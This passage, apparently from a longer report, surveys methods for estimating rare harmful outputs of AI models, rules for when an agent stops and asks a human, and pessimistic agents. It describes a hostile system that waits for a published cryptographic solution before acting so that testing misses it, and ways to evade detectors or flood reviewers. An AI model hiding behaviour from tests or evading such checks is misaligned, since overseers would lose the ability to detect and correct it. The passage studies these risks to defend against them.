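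| Event | Probability | Plain sampling | Trained model | Overall saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rare token | 10^-8 to 10^-7 | 87 million | 349 | More than 800 times |
| Three tokens in a set order | 1.3 × 10^-6 | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35 times |
| Three tokens in any order | 3.7 × 10^-6 | 805,000 | 4,096 | 11 times |
| Three common tokens in any order | 0.0066 | 455 | 256 | None (about 150 times the computing) |

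The saving shrinks as the event becomes more complicated, and a harmful plan is far more complicated than three tokens. The training also needs a signal for when the model is getting closer to the event, which is easy to supply for a token and much harder for "deletes a customer's records". If the signal misses one way the event can happen, the samples may never reveal the omission. Errors were larger on Gemma than on GPT-2.

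Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, estimate the probability of rare outputs without building a second model. They let the original model write many answers in parallel and pause it at intervals. At each pause they copy the unfinished answers that look more likely to lead to the rare output, drop some of the others, and adjust the statistical weight of each remaining answer to compensate. In one test, a small story-writing model had a probability of 1.24 × 10^-5 of producing a toxic story. Over 40 runs, the best settings gave an average estimate within 1% to 4% of this figure. But the typical spread between runs was larger than the probability itself, so a single run could easily mislead. The method was at best about twice as efficient as plain sampling.

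Liu and colleagues' method has a practical advantage when people redefine harm. They lowered the threshold for toxicity and reused the old samples. At the lowest threshold, the best versions of their method estimated the new probability to within 3%, while two methods that sample from a biased distribution underestimated it by about 60%.

### Reading the probability from the weights

All these methods run the model many times. The Alignment Research Center hopes to analyse the model's structure instead. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates the possible gain with a catastrophe that requires three independent conditions, each with a one-in-a-million chance. Plain sampling would need roughly 10^18 runs to see one such catastrophe. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate the probability of each separately, using about three million runs in total, and multiply the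 results.

Progress so far has been on much simpler objects than language models. In 2025 the Center reported a method that matches sampling at estimating the chance that a random point lies on the right side of each of many random planes. It also had a method for neural networks with random weights, and partial results for a two-layer network in which only the second layer is trained.

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) describes the method for random networks. The method starts from a summary of the possible inputs, such as their averages and how they vary together, and calculates how each layer changes that summary, without running the network on any input. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It helped even more with rare events. Using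 about as much arithmetic as sampling n inputs, it sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/n to within 30%.

The method often took longer to run than sampling because nobody had optimised the code. More seriously, it relies on the weights being random. Training creates particular patterns that the summary leaves out, and those patterns could be what makes a model dangerous. The Center has an idea for tracking them during training, but expects this step to be much harder. If the tracking used as much computing as the training, it would double the total, which the Center considers well worth it to avoid a catastrophe.

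An example from the Alignment Research Center shows how such a calculation can go wrong. Let h be a complicated function that gives 0 or 1 about equally often. One layer of a network calculates h(x), and the next calculates it again and outputs 1 if the two results agree. They always agree, so the output is always 1. A method that summarises one layer at a time keeps no record of where the first result came from, so it treats the two results as independent coin tosses and estimates the chance of a 1 as one half.

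There is also a general barrier. Accurately estimating the average output of an arbitrary program is at least as hard as the problems that computer scientists call NP-hard, for which nobody knows a fast method. Consider a logical formula that requires C conditions to hold at once, each of which rules out one of the eight settings of three on-off switches. Treating the conditions as independent gives

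P(a random setting satisfies all of them) ≈ (7/8)^C

This is the right average for randomly generated formulas, but it can be very wrong for a formula that somebody chose. The same applies to a trained network, because its weights were selected by training. The Center answers that estimates only have to be good enough to detect when a system would deliberately cause a catastrophe, rather than accurate in every case. It argues that the training process that produced such a system must have contained information about it.

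Even a perfect estimate applies only to one distribution of inputs. The Center acknowledges that its methods may reveal little about the inputs a system will meet in use. For example, a hostile system might wait to act until it sees the solution to a cryptographic puzzle, which it expects someone to publish years later. If the testers cannot produce that solution, their distribution may give it a negligible probability, and the system will look safe.

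### Rules for stopping and asking

A fallback limits the damage without anyone having to know how the agent would have behaved. The agent should use it when

P(serious error) × loss from the error > cost of stopping

with the probability judged after the agent has seen the input. This is the rule behind the earlier result that the agent should question a $10 million invoice whenever the chance of a problem exceeds one in two million. If the person who answers catches only a share r of the errors, the left-hand side shrinks to r × P × loss, so a careless reviewer makes asking less worthwhile.

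In the simplest version, the agent asks about every invoice above a fixed amount, whether or not it looks strange. If the company thinks that about one invoice in 10,000 might be bad, and each question costs $5, that amount should be $50,000. If 1% of invoices are larger than that, the questions cost $50,000 a year. In return, the most the company can lose on an unreviewed payment falls from $10 million to $50,000. A thief who succeeds 100 times before an auditor notices takes at most $5 million instead of $1 billion. This protects the company against fatal strings that nobody has found, and a thief can avoid the check only by asking for less money. The company would still need a limit on each supplier's total, to stop a thief from splitting one large bill into many small ones.

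A limit on size does not help when small inputs can do great harm, so many designers add a detector for unfamiliar inputs. Detectors miss some dangerous inputs and flag some ordinary ones. Suppose one flags 99% of dangerous invoices and 1% of ordinary ones. In a year it raises about 10,000 false alarms, which cost $50,000 to check, and prevents at most $9,900 of the expected accidental losses from the known string. The detector therefore costs more than it saves if accidents are the only risk, but it pays for itself if the chance of a thief stealing $10 million is also more than about 0.4% a year.

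That calculation assumes that the detector catches 99% of thieves, and there is little evidence for such a figure. One approach is to flag inputs to which a model of the training data assigns low probability. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues trained such models on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and then tested them on pictures of house numbers. The models assigned higher probabilities to the house numbers than to the kind of photographs they were trained on, so a detector that flags improbable inputs would have missed the house numbers. A classifier's own confidence is no more reliable, since a standard network can label an image of static as a cat with more than 90% confidence.

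Opponents make detection harder still. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten published detectors and defeated all of them with attacks designed to evade them. These are old results on image models, and detectors have improved since, but the reason for the failures still applies. A detector is usually another learned model with its own unfamiliar inputs, so the opponent has to find an input that fools both models. This can take much more effort than fooling one, as the tests of Anthropic's filters suggest.

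### An agent that assumes the worst plausible case

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, build the fallback into the agent's reasoning instead of attaching a detector. Their agent assigns probabilities to many models of the world and keeps the most probable ones, enough to cover a share β of the total probability. It then judges each plan by the lowest expected reward that any of these models gives it. If even the best plan scores poorly, the agent can hand the decision to a mentor, either a person or a program that the designers already trust.

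Suppose an invoice agent gives ordinary trade a probability of 99%, new supplier software 0.9% and fraud 0.1%. With β at 99%, it considers only ordinary trade, so it pays. With β at 99.95%, it must also consider fraud. Paying looks terrible under the fraud model, so the agent asks its mentor.

This resembles minimax, but the opponent can choose only among models that the agent finds plausible. As the agent learns, it drops models it grows confident are wrong, so it becomes less timid. The agent also doesn't need a list of disasters to avoid.

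Cohen and Hutter prove two results, assuming the agent's models include the truth. First, for any small δ, the designer can make the agent cautious enough that, with probability at least 1 − δ, it never causes an event of a kind that has not happened before. Second, in the long run the agent does at least as well as its mentor, and the chance that it asks for help tends to zero.

The first guarantee is unusual because it covers events that nobody thought to specify, but it covers only unprecedented ones. If the mentor once paid a forged invoice, the guarantee does not rule out a second such payment, because it has a precedent. The agent is also an idealisation. Nobody can carry out its calculation for a rich set of models, and an approximation that leaves out the true explanation loses the guarantee. The agent is therefore a standard for practical systems to approach, as is the cautious imitator,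 which applies a similar idea to copying a person.

### When stopping is what the opponent wants

A fallback gives opponents something new to attack. In the earlier example, a competitor froze an honest supplier's payments by sending bizarre invoices in the supplier's name. An opponent can also overwhelm the reviewers. Sending 10,000 strange invoices costs almost nothing, while checking them costs the company $50,000. If its staff can check 100 a day, the queue takes 100 days to clear. The company must then delay honest suppliers or check less carefully, which a thief may exploit. Alarms also help an opponent learn which invoices the agent questions and adjust the next one, much as someone can guess a string by confirming one character at a time.

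The company can reduce these problems by limiting how many questions any one supplier can trigger, confirming a supplier's identity before freezing anything, and keeping the reasons for an alarm private. These measures make the attack harder, but they do not bring the cost of a question back down to $5 when thousands of genuine invoices look strange on the same day.

Some agents have no safe default. The Alignment Research Center notes in passing that blocking a system's output in a high-stakes situation might itself be catastrophic. A program that flies an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, and one that controls a patient's ventilator cannot wait for a reply. The rule for falling back still applies, but the damage from stopping is comparable to the damage from an error. If an error would do $10 million of damage and stopping would do $5 million, the agent should stop only when it thinks an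 error is more likely than not. Otherwise it has to act on an input that nobody prepared it for.

The designer of such an agent has to build in sensible behaviour in advance, and how difficult this is depends on how much the designer knows about the agent's faults. Known faults have been easy to repair, as with the dangerous gaps in Fern's chip design and the glitch tokens. General protection against faults that nobody has located has been far harder, and has made image classifiers less accurate on ordinary photographs and a Go program weaker at Go.
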